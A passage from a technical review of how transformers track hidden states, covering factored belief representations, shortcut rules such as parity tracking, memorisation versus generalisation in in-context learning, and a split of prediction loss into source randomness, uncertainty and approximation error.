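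Two replies from 2026 offer other explanations. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A network needs accurate distances to compute gravity accurately, but in the released network a linear readout of the token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became scattered clouds.

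Liu and colleagues then trained networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the inputs. When the context was 100 positions long, the activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only two positions, $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The longer context gave more accurate forecasts. For a known strength of the star's gravity, the ellipse, the planet's position on it and its direction of travel determine the rest of the orbit. A network that fits ellipses therefore still distinguishes orbits with different futures, even if it doesn't represent the force in a simple form.

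Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the pretrained network without changing its weights. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated with the true force at only 0.05. The deeper layers had changed most, and information about speed and distance had become harder to read.

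The baseline of 0.45 is easy to beat because force depends nonlinearly on position, so a linear probe on raw coordinates cannot compute it. A nonlinear predictor using the same inputs would better show how much the network contributes. Internò and colleagues also blame fine-tuning data in which every star has the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, but the force formulas came from fine-tuning on systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

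Internò and colleagues also address a different question in their reply. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model by what it learns from new data, so by their definition, losing the force during fine-tuning is a failure. The frozen probe shows that the pretrained activations contained information about force, but not that the network used it to predict orbits, because Internò and colleagues did not edit the represented force and check whether the predicted path changed.

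## What happens when linked unknowns are tracked separately?

A factored representation also merges histories. It keeps a separate belief for each part of the hidden state, so two histories that support the same belief about each part lead to the same internal state, even if only one of them implies that the parts are linked.

Suppose an observer knows that two hidden bits are equal and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The joint belief gives probability 1/2 to the pair 00 and 1/2 to the pair 11. Separate beliefs correctly give each bit even odds. But a predictor that has only the separate beliefs must multiply them to get the probability of a pair, so each of the four pairs gets probability 1/4. The predicted probability that the bits match is then 1/2, when it should be 1.

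When the two bits are tracked separately, evidence about one also fails to change the belief about the other. Suppose each bit has a sensor that reports it correctly 90% of the time.

| Sensor reports | Second bit is 1, joint belief | Second bit is 1, separate beliefs | Bits match, separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| first reads 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| both read 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
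| first reads 1, second reads 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The separate beliefs are too cautious when the sensors agree and too confident when they conflict.

The information that separate beliefs leave out is the total correlation,

$$C(\eta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\eta\,\|\,\eta_1\otimes\cdots\otimes\eta_N\bigr),$$

where $\eta_n$ is the belief about part $n$ alone and $\otimes$ multiplies the parts' probabilities for every combination. For the two equal bits, it is one bit. No other set of separate beliefs comes closer to the joint belief in KL divergence. The next forecast may suffer less than this, or not at all, because a token usually depends on only some of what the joint belief contains.

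### When nothing is lost

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues express the requirement that the parts be independent given the token in terms of matrices. The belief must start without correlations, and every token's matrix must split into one matrix per part,

$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

Each part's belief then follows an exact update that uses only that part's matrix. The parts may still influence one another, as long as the observer can see the influence in the token. For example, if one part's visible output changes how a second part moves, the observer still knows which rules the second part is following.

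Noise can break the condition even when the parts move independently. Suppose there are two independent fair bits, and a token that names both correctly 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the four pairs at random. After the token 11, the pair 11 has probability 0.85 and each other pair has 0.05, so each bit is 1 with probability 0.9. If the observer then learns that the first bit is 0, the token must have been noise, and the probability that the second bit is 1 should fall to 0.5, but an observer who tracks the bits separately would leave it at 0.9.

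The loss in this example is small. The token provides 1.15 bits of information about the pair, and the separate beliefs keep 1.06 of them.

The two forms of belief also differ in their geometry, so researchers can tell them apart in a network. Beliefs about five independent parts with three dimensions each have only ten degrees of freedom. In a joint representation, these beliefs form a curved surface that spans 242 dimensions, while in a factored representation they occupy a flat ten-dimensional space.

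### Five hidden parts in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues built a source from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks running in parallel. At each step, each of the five processes emits one symbol, and a single token represents the combination, giving a vocabulary of 432 tokens. The network receives only the token's number, which doesn't show that the token stands for five symbols.

The main transformer had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and it trained on sequences of eight tokens. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. This number fell during training and settled at 11. By the same measure, exact beliefs would need 10 dimensions in factored form and 135 in joint form.

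A residual stream of 120 numbers could not have held the full joint belief, so this result alone does not show a preference for the factored form. Networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers provide stronger evidence, because they had ample room for the joint form and still used the factored one. Results were similar with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens, and with a source whose parts form a chain, where the symbols of earlier parts determine how later parts behave.

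To find where the network represents its belief about each part, the researchers varied one part's symbols while holding the other four fixed, then looked at which directions the activations moved in. Each part moved the activations mainly in two directions, and training made each pair nearly orthogonal to the others. The five parts used 14 dimensions when counted separately but 12 when counted together, so they still overlapped slightly. The token embeddings also had about 12 significant directions, the number needed to identify the five symbols separately, so the network already broke each token into its symbols at the embedding stage.

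Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about belief tracking. First, in these sources, the belief about a part and the forecast for that part's next symbol determine each other, so a network could factor its forecasts without keeping any further belief. Second, the output layer may favour factoring because it exponentiates a weighted sum of the activations. Adding five separate contributions therefore multiplies five probabilities, which gives the right forecast for independent parts. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements just before that layer.

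Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the same tendency. A simple recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions with 32 units and about 16 with 64. An LSTM with 32 units spread its activations over more than 10. A recurrent network with 256 units had enough dimensions for the joint form but stayed much closer to the factored one. All these networks learned the noise-free source, where factoring loses no information.

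### A stage of training or a lasting approximation?

Shai and colleagues replaced a share of the tokens with random ones to see what transformers do when factoring loses information. The random tokens link the beliefs about the parts, as in the two-bit example. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, but what happened later depended on the noise level.

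| Share of tokens replaced | Activations at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | almost the same as without noise |
| 10% to 20% | somewhat more dimensions; at 20%, still close to the factored count |
| 30% to 50% | increasingly more dimensions, but still closer to the factored form than to the joint one |

At high noise, the network first learned the factored form and then partly moved away from it. Shai and colleagues describe this form as an attractor, which networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss. They take this as evidence of a built-in preference for factoring. A simpler explanation is possible, because gradient descent often learns the most useful features first, and separate beliefs provide most of the achievable improvement in prediction, as in the two-bit example. A network with no preference for factoring could therefore pass through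 the same stage.

The factored form lasted at low noise, but it is less clear that the network made its predictions without using the correlations. The dimension count leaves out the weakest 5% of the variance, and weak correlations could be stored there. Emneby and colleagues' interventions on Mess3 showed that variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. A better test would compare the network's loss with that of the best predictor restricted to separate beliefs. If the network's loss is lower, it must have kept some of the correlations.

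### Factoring by design

Engineers deliberately used separate beliefs about linked variables long before anyone found them in transformers. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) addressed systems with many interacting variables, such as the vehicles on a freeway. In such systems, the exact belief soon links every variable to every other, even if each one directly affects only a few.

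Their method starts each step with a separate belief about each group of variables. It applies the exact update, which creates correlations between the groups. It then discards those correlations and carries only the separate beliefs into the next step.

Discarding something at every step could make the error grow without limit. Boyen and Koller proved that it does not, provided the system is random enough. Let $\gamma$ be the overlap between the next-state distributions of the two most dissimilar states, the same quantity that appears in Akman and colleagues' bound for truncation. One random transition brings any two beliefs $\varphi$ and $\psi$ closer together:

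$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\varphi'\,\|\,\psi')\le(1-\gamma)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\varphi\,\|\,\psi).$$

Observations do not increase the divergence on average. If each projection adds at most $\varepsilon$, the expected error is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

When parts move independently and become linked only through shared observations, $\gamma$ can be taken from the slowest-mixing part. The Mess3 parts in the noisy-token experiment have an overlap of 0.45, so for a source made only of such parts, the expected error would be at most 2.2 times the error of one projection. The theorem assumes finitely many hidden states, so it does not cover the Bloch Walks. If the hidden state never changes, $\gamma$ is zero and there is no guarantee. For example, if two bits are equal and never change, the discarded link between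 them always stays relevant.

The bound holds on average over possible observations, so the error can be large after an unlikely sequence, although later transitions shrink it again. When each part depends on at most $r$ parts and influences at most $q$, the guaranteed rate falls to $(\gamma/r)^q$. Boyen and Koller tested the method on a freeway model with ten variables, using three different groupings of the variables.

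| Groups | Guaranteed rate | Average KL divergence from the exact belief | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| two weakly linked groups of five | $4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| the same groups, each split in two | $7\times10^{-8}$ | 0.015 | 20 times |
| three groups chosen without regard to the links | $4\times10^{-10}$ | 0.13 | 20 times |

A rate of $4\times10^{-8}$ would allow the error to reach 25 million times that of a single projection, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about this model's accuracy. The actual errors were small and, apart from occasional spikes, did not build up over 1,000 steps. The choice of groups mattered far more, changing the average error by a factor of about 200. A tracker can keep the most important links without keeping them all by letting the groups overlap. In a model of a water purification plant, this cut the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015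 but gave a smaller speed-up.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to trained networks. Boyen and Koller's algorithm updates exactly between projections, whereas a network may also make errors in the update. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens and recover a correlation that one of its summaries left out, which the algorithm cannot do.

A small KL divergence may not be the right goal when someone acts on the belief. In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier propose judging an approximation in decision problems with a hidden state by how much expected utility is lost by using it. Tracking the two equal bits separately does no harm to someone betting on the first bit, but it gives a bet that the bits match a 50% chance of winning when it is certain to win.

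### Two agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in feedback* proves that separate beliefs about two agents in a loop can be exact, even though the agents constantly influence each other. The first agent receives a symbol, updates its hidden state and emits a symbol. The second agent receives that symbol and produces the next input for the first. An observer who sees both streams of symbols knows everything that passes between the agents, so the observer can update the belief about each one separately. The belief about one of the agents must also include its latest output, which has not yet taken effect.

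The researchers trained four-layer transformers on such loops. When one agent was based on Mess3 and the other on a two-state source, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, they replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. The edit moved the forecast about 98% of the way to the exact forecast for the new combination. They edited the activations after the last layer, so the experiment tests the current forecast but not later updates.

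In two loops that included a different two-state source, the edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap between the forecast and its target in three of four cases. In the fourth, for unknown reasons, they left the forecast further from its target than it was without an edit.

Factoring beliefs reduces the number of dimensions more as the number of agents grows. In a version of the game of telephone, each agent passes its output to the next one in a ring. With five agents, exact beliefs take up to 40 dimensions in factored form and 59,048 in joint form. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number for factored beliefs.

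When one agent's outputs are hidden, the observer must infer them from their effect on the visible agent, so any uncertainty about one agent becomes uncertainty about the other. In a test with two five-state agents, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when both agents' outputs were visible and about 22 when only one agent's were.

The trained transformers followed this pattern. Those that saw both streams used 16 dimensions on average, while those that saw only one used 27 or 28. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, ranging from 2 to 21 dimensions, but there was no increase in the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance. All 15 networks came within 0.005 nats of the best possible loss. The networks therefore did not remain limited to separate beliefs when correlations mattered for prediction and they had room to represent them.

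### From small networks to frontier models

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models also factor their beliefs. They argue that models trained on massive datasets will be under extreme pressure to do so, because a joint belief about everything in a text could not fit in the residual stream. They infer this from their theory, and their experiments involve only small networks.

A model short of space does not have to keep fully separate beliefs. It could also drop old evidence, merge histories or keep joint beliefs about a few closely linked unknowns, as Boyen and Koller's method does with its groups of variables. Separate beliefs can also run out of room. If each needs its own orthogonal directions, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers holds at most 2,048 two-dimensional beliefs. In the experiments with five parts, the mapping from symbols to tokens never changed, so the network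 could store it in its weights. Feder and Urbanke's source of coordinate pairs uses a new mapping for every sequence, which makes the parts much harder to find.

Direct evidence from large models is scarce. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B down into many features that are rarely active together. Levinson then searched for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs over a few states would. In five of the 13 candidate groups and none of the three control groups, the whole group predicted next-token probabilities better than its best single feature did on at least one of two sets of samples.

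Only one of the five also had support from an intervention. It seems to track grammatical person, and pushing the activations towards one of its corners tended to produce text of the matching kind. Its score was 0.419, compared with up to 0.358 for the control groups. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners of the triangle, not in the interior, where the model would be unsure which state applies. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. On a small transformer trained on a five-part source, where the right answer was known, the same method found all five parts but recovered the beliefs about them with a mean $R^2$ of only 0.61.

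*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when language models infer the mean and spread of a series of numbers, their activations are not a simple sum of a part for the mean and a part for the spread. The theory does not predict a clean separation here, because a single surprising number is evidence about both. Still, the result shows that separate representations are not universal in language models, at least for numerical data. Neither study tests what separate tracking would get wrong. Such a test would give a model evidence about one of two linked unknowns and measure how far its belief about the other moves.

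## When do networks use a shortcut rule in place of the full update?

Suppose a lamp starts switched off, and each token either presses its switch or does nothing. An exact tracker updates its belief at every press. A shortcut that takes less computation is to count the presses and check whether the total is even. Both methods give the same answer in principle, but a network using the shortcut has to learn which totals are even, and some totals may never have appeared in training.

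A shortcut rule takes less computation than the exact update and matches it on most training inputs, but fails on others. Counting, as a network learns it, is a shortcut rule that replaces a long chain of updates with a shallower computation. Other shortcut rules replace the best predictor for the training data with a simpler one whose forecasts are usually close.

### Skipping the steps

The idea goes back to Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They considered machines without randomness, whose next state follows from the current state and the token,

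$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},x_t).$$

They defined a shortcut as a family of networks that computes these states for every input of length $T$, using a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$. Such a shortcut makes no mistakes, but a network is unreliable when training teaches it only part of the shortcut.

Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut with about $\log T$ layers always exists, using the same doubling scheme that can track cyclic sources. Many machines need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes splits such a machine into counters that wrap around after a fixed number and memory cells that a token can overwrite, and a single transformer layer can simulate either part. The exceptions are machines that contain something as complicated as the rearrangements of five items. The lamp needs only one layer, in which attention measures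 the fraction of tokens that are presses and the feedforward network converts that fraction into even or odd.

Training finds shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using inputs of 100 tokens. For every machine with finitely many states, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy at some depth, although individual runs were unstable.

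The same networks did worse on the lamp when presses became more or less common than in training. In training, each token was a press with probability 1/2, so the total was usually near 50. The networks were trained on at most a million inputs, and the chance that any of a million inputs contains 75 or more presses is about one in four. If 90% of the test tokens are presses, the average total is 90. A feedforward network that has learned separately whether each total is even has no basis for classifying 90 correctly. Accuracy fell on totals that were rare in training, while an LSTM remained perfect.

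### Tracking rearrangements through their parity

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order. The trained models used one of two methods.

Some networks composed the rearrangements in parallel, much like the doubling scheme, with each layer covering twice as much of the input as the one before. This works because composing the rearrangements in pairs, as in $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$, has the same effect as applying all four one at a time.

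Other models first worked out the parity. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity $\epsilon$ is 0 if the number of swaps is even and 1 if it is odd. The parity of the current order $s_t$ is then

$$\epsilon(s_t)=\sum_{i\le t}\epsilon(a_i)\bmod 2.$$

Tracking parity is like tracking the lamp, with odd rearrangements as the presses, so a fixed number of layers is enough. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects, so it supplies only one of the 6.9 bits the model needs. The model computes the rest through a correction that, like the parallel method, combines longer stretches of input in deeper layers.

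Both methods can give the same answers, so Li and colleagues examined the models' activations. They ran a model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first rearrangement. In one layer, they then overwrote the copy's activations, up to a chosen position, with those from the original. If the model composes in parallel, information about the first rearrangement moves to later positions as it passes up the layers, so the researchers had to overwrite exponentially longer stretches in deeper layers to recover the original answer. In the parity models, overwriting a shorter stretch in the middle layers could restore everything about the answer except its parity, which had already reached the final position.

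Linear probes gave matching results. They could decode the parity from early layers of the parity models, long before the full order, but only from the last layer of the parallel models or not at all. The parity models also had early attention heads that picked out the odd rearrangements. Li and colleagues found no sign of models that simulate one rearrangement after another, but they caution that a model can match all these patterns without carrying out exactly the proposed algorithm.

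Both the parallel and the parity models were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly, but the parallel models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. In the parity models, the full order went wrong first while the parity stayed correct for longer, so the correction failed before the parity calculation did. A lack of layers is unlikely to explain these failures, because most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, whose 12 layers could in principle combine 4,096 rearrangements.

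Architecture and earlier training had the most influence on which method a model learned, while model size had little. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the method.

| Model and earlier training | Method it learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without training on text | about half of the models each |
| Pythia, trained on text | mostly parallel composition |
| Pythia, no earlier training | mostly parity first |
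| Either, first trained on documents in which certain rearrangements tend to occur together | always parallel composition |
| Either, first trained to output only the parity | parity first |

Training on parity also led Pythia models pretrained on text to use the shortcut, when they would otherwise have composed in parallel. No general theory yet explains which method a network will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists this as an open question, asking when training leads transformers to algebraic shortcuts instead of sequential or parallel composition.

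### Why new lengths cause trouble

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, offer an explanation for the abrupt failures. They measured how many training sequences a network needs to learn a task at all lengths together, $N_{\text{joint}}$, and how many separate networks need for each length $n$ alone, $N_n$. The ratio

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_n N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

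is well above 1 if practice at one length helps at the others, as it should when a network learns a single update and reuses it. For addition modulo 5 with up to ten numbers, transformers had ratios of about 1 or less. When they wrote out the running sums after reading the whole input, the ratio was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took about 3.6 times as much data as learning them separately. LSTMs had ratios far above 1 when they had to output either only the final sum or each running sum as its number arrived. Networks with high ratios were also the ones that coped with longer inputs.

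Even for the lamp, a transformer needed about 11,700 training sequences, while an LSTM needed two. Each sequence had up to 30 tokens, and the networks were given the correct state as a target after every token.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. But their ratio measures how much training is needed, and the parallel method could produce a low ratio even if the network uses one algorithm for all lengths. Each layer has its own weights, so learning to combine pairs in the first layer doesn't train the fourth layer to combine blocks of eight.

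Recurrence can help with long inputs, but not always. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give the final order of five objects after 256 swaps. A standard transformer was right 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the 120 possible orders, while a transformer with a recurrent loop was right 97.3% of the time. When the sequences contained arbitrary rearrangements instead of swaps, every model scored between 0.7% and 1.5%.

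### Memorising tasks or generalising over them

A network that has to infer its source from the sequence can also save computation by assuming less about the source. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers only on $D$ tasks drawn from a broad family. They call $D$ the task diversity. In each of three settings, they compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors.

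| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls drawn from one of $D$ urns | weighs the $D$ urns by how well they explain the draws | uses the colours drawn so far |
| Noisy values of one of $D$ linear functions | weighs the $D$ functions | fits a new function to the values |
| Labelled items from a set of $D$, then a noisy copy of one of them | recalls the item's label from training | finds the label in the sequence |

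The memorising predictor is the Bayes predictor for the training data, because its prior contains exactly the $D$ training tasks. The generalising predictor is the Bayes predictor for the whole family of tasks, but on the training data it acts as a shortcut rule, since it doesn't need to store individual tasks and usually has a somewhat higher loss.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%. Each draw changes the memorising predictor's odds by a factor of four, as each flip did for the coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8. With two colours, the generalising predictor forecasts red with probability (red balls drawn + 1)/(draws + 2).

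| Draws so far | Memorising forecast of red | Generalising forecast of red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8 red of 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 80 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 53 red of 100 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The first three rows are typical of the training urns, and the forecasts are close. The last row is typical of a new urn that is half red. The shortcut works much better there, because the memorising predictor converts a surplus of six red balls into odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the 80% urn.

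With few tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks like the generalising one. At intermediate diversity, they generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Their formula for the log odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

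Here $\Delta L$ is the amount by which the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting. If $M$ and $G$ are the two forecasts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability, the predicted behaviour of the network is the mixture

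$$\sigma(\eta)\,M+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G.$$

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term keeps growing with $N$, so memorising can take over later. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch,

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time. More tasks take more space to store, so the switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. The measured switching times followed this prediction except for the last two, which were later.

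The researchers fitted the three constants in each setting to checkpoints from 11 training runs. Across 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task dimension, the formula predicted the networks' outputs with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also worked for combinations of training time and diversity they had left out of the fit.

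The fit is impressive for a formula with three constants, but it was tested on sequences from the training tasks, and the formula covers only the period after other simple rules have dropped out. A good fit also doesn't show that the network contains two predictors and weighs them by the evidence. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller in wider networks, which memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a compressed program may be a poor measure of complexity for a transformer.

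### Four predictors for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind such a switch. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. Each chain has ten visible states, and the next state depends only on the current one, so the only hidden fact is which chain produced the sequence. The network may or may not memorise the chains, and it can use the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs.

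| Predictor | How it forecasts | Circuit in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| State counts | repeats the frequencies of states so far | the first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward network converts the average into a forecast |
| Transition counts | uses what followed the current state before | an induction head |
| Recall from states | identifies the chain from state frequencies, then uses its stored transitions | the same average, which the feedforward networks combine with the current state |
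| Recall from transitions | identifies the chain from pairs, then uses its stored transitions | the second attention layer averages encoded pairs into a "task vector", which a feedforward network decodes |

An induction head needs both attention layers. The first copies each state into the position after it. The second compares the current state with these copies to locate the positions that followed that state's earlier occurrences, then averages the states at those positions.

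The task vector resembles a belief state over the training chains. Inserting the vector from one chain's sequence into another's made the network predict using the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear decoders indicated that the vector encodes the probability of each training chain rather than the transition frequencies.

All the networks started with state counts. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to recall from states and then gradually to recall from transitions. With more chains, they switched abruptly to transition counts. Extrapolating the time to memorisation suggests that these networks would eventually move on to recall from transitions if there were up to about 7,000 chains, but with more they would keep using transition counts however long they trained. A second method put this threshold near 5,000.

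The lower threshold depends on how fast the circuits form. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The first circuit to predict well takes over the output and receives most of the training signal, so forming earlier can determine which circuit the network uses. Near the threshold, some of 64 runs on the same family of chains formed an induction head early and others never did. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no separate term for how fast circuits form. Slowing one circuit doesn't change either predictor's loss or complexity, so the formula could account for the shift only through its fitted constants.

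The upper threshold depends on architecture. For an ideal Bayesian with unlimited memory, recall from transitions always has a lower training loss than transition counts. Gibson and colleagues point out that this ranking could reverse for a real network when $K$ is large, because the network has to store and retrieve a table of 100 transition probabilities for every chain. In a simplified recall circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoding network lowered the threshold about tenfold. Adding dimensions to the task vector raised the threshold roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a whole transition table. Adding a layer to the encoding network made almost no difference. The main bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving a chain's transition probabilities from its identity.

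### Inputs that expose a shortcut

Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which a shortcut rule gives a wrong answer. The rule's error rate on ordinary data is the probability of $B$, which can be tiny, as it is for long runs of presses on the lamp. When it is, new test data from the same source rarely reveals the errors, and training does little to correct them because inputs in $B$ contribute so little to the average loss. A useful test makes inputs in $B$ common, for example by using unusual totals, longer sequences or tasks from outside the training set.

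If a shortcut relies on a clue that always agrees with the answer in training, detecting it requires test cases where the clue no longer predicts the answer. In the experiments of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), one such clue was whether the final answer token stood at an even or odd position in the written-out reasoning. When this position no longer predicted the answer, models trained on the full written-out reasoning often still answered according to it.

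More varied training data can prevent some shortcuts. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a retrieval task in which two distances within each training sequence are always equal. A rule based on position alone therefore achieves perfect training accuracy, but it fails when the two distances differ. The paper proves that if the distances vary enough from one training sequence to another, the network learns to find the answer by content instead.

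Sometimes a network uses different rules at two positions, but its behavior on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal this. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer on sequences that interleave several systems. Each system repeatedly multiplies a five-dimensional vector by its own fixed matrix. A label at the start of each segment identifies the system, and when a system returns, the network has to continue it from where it stopped. For the first forecast after a system returns, the network can identify the system only from the label. For the second, it can also check which system could have produced the vector it has just seen.

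The researchers first replaced the label with that of another system in the sequence. The first forecast went wrong, but later ones hardly changed, so the later forecasts depended little on the label. The researchers then arranged the sequences so that every system would continue with the same vector, which meant that vector could not identify the system. With two systems, the first forecast remained accurate, but the squared error of the second rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. An exact predictor would have kept using the label, which still identified the system.

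## Is a misprediction due to the approximation or to the training prior?

A predictor can apply Bayes' rule exactly and still be badly wrong. In the urn example, the memorising predictor gave red a probability of 0.80 after 53 red balls in 100 draws, because its prior contained only urns with 20% or 80% red. A network that made the same forecast would approximate the Bayes predictor for its training data well. To tell whether a network's error comes from its approximation, we have to check whether that Bayes predictor makes the same error.

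### Three parts of the loss

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, derive a split of the log loss that makes this check precise. Let $q$ be the network's forecast, $Q$ the Bayes predictor's forecast and $\theta$ the parameters of the source. If the sequences come from the training family, the expected loss on the next token is

$$\underbrace{H(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)}_{\text{randomness of the source}}+\underbrace{I(x_{t+1};\theta\mid x_{1:t})}_{\text{cost of not knowing the source}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,q)}_{\text{gap to Bayes}}.$$

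A network's prediction loss has three parts. The first comes from the source's randomness, and even a predictor that knows the source's parameter $\theta$ cannot avoid it. The second is the extra loss the Bayes predictor incurs because it does not know $\theta$. The third is the network's extra loss relative to the Bayes predictor, and only this part is approximation error. Feder and Urbanke call the sum of the second and third parts the regret.

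The earlier coin's bias towards heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. After one flip, the Bayes predictor gives a probability of 0.68 that the next flip will match it. If a network predicts 0.8 instead, its expected loss is 0.962 bits, of which 0.722 come from the coin's randomness, 0.182 from not knowing its bias and 0.058 from the approximation.

Over a whole sequence, the extra loss from not knowing the source adds up to the information that the tokens provide about $\theta$. For this coin, the total is at most one bit because there are only two equally likely biases. For a hidden Markov model, $\theta$ can also include the current hidden state. Including it moves some loss from the first term to the second but leaves the gap to Bayes unchanged.

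### Learning a hidden table

Feder and Urbanke applied this split to their source of coordinate pairs, where each sequence has a new hidden table that assigns the 16 pairs to 16 labels. They trained each size of transformer twice and tested the networks on 3,840 new sequences. Where the table below gives two values, they are from the two training runs.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens, bits | Total gap to Bayes over the sequence, bits |
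|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor, given the table | – | 0.0373 | – |
| Bayes predictor | – | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the coordinates | – | 0.124 | – |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 | 108, 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 | 100, 99 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 | 94, 56 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 | 89, 37 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.0402, 0.0397 | 9.6, 8.5 |

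The predictor that ignores the coordinates treats the labels as 16 unrelated symbols, so it has to estimate 240 free transition probabilities, while the two coordinate chains have only 58. After training on 6.4 million sequences, the two-layer models had slightly higher regret than the predictor that ignores the coordinates. They apparently learned how often each label follows another but not which labels share a coordinate, so they could not use evidence about one label to predict what follows another.

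The tokens contain enough information to work out the table. Over the sequence, the Bayes predictor's total loss is 27.5 bits higher than it would be if it knew the table, and identifying one of about 260 million distinct tables takes 27.95 bits. By the end, the predictor's remaining uncertainty about the table is therefore less than half a bit on average.

Feder and Urbanke suggest that a network needs several layers to find the table. One layer can count what follows each label. Later layers can compare these counts, since two labels with the same first coordinate lead to the same distribution over the next first coordinate. The network can forecast each coordinate separately only after these steps. Feder and Urbanke did not check this hypothesis against the networks' activations.

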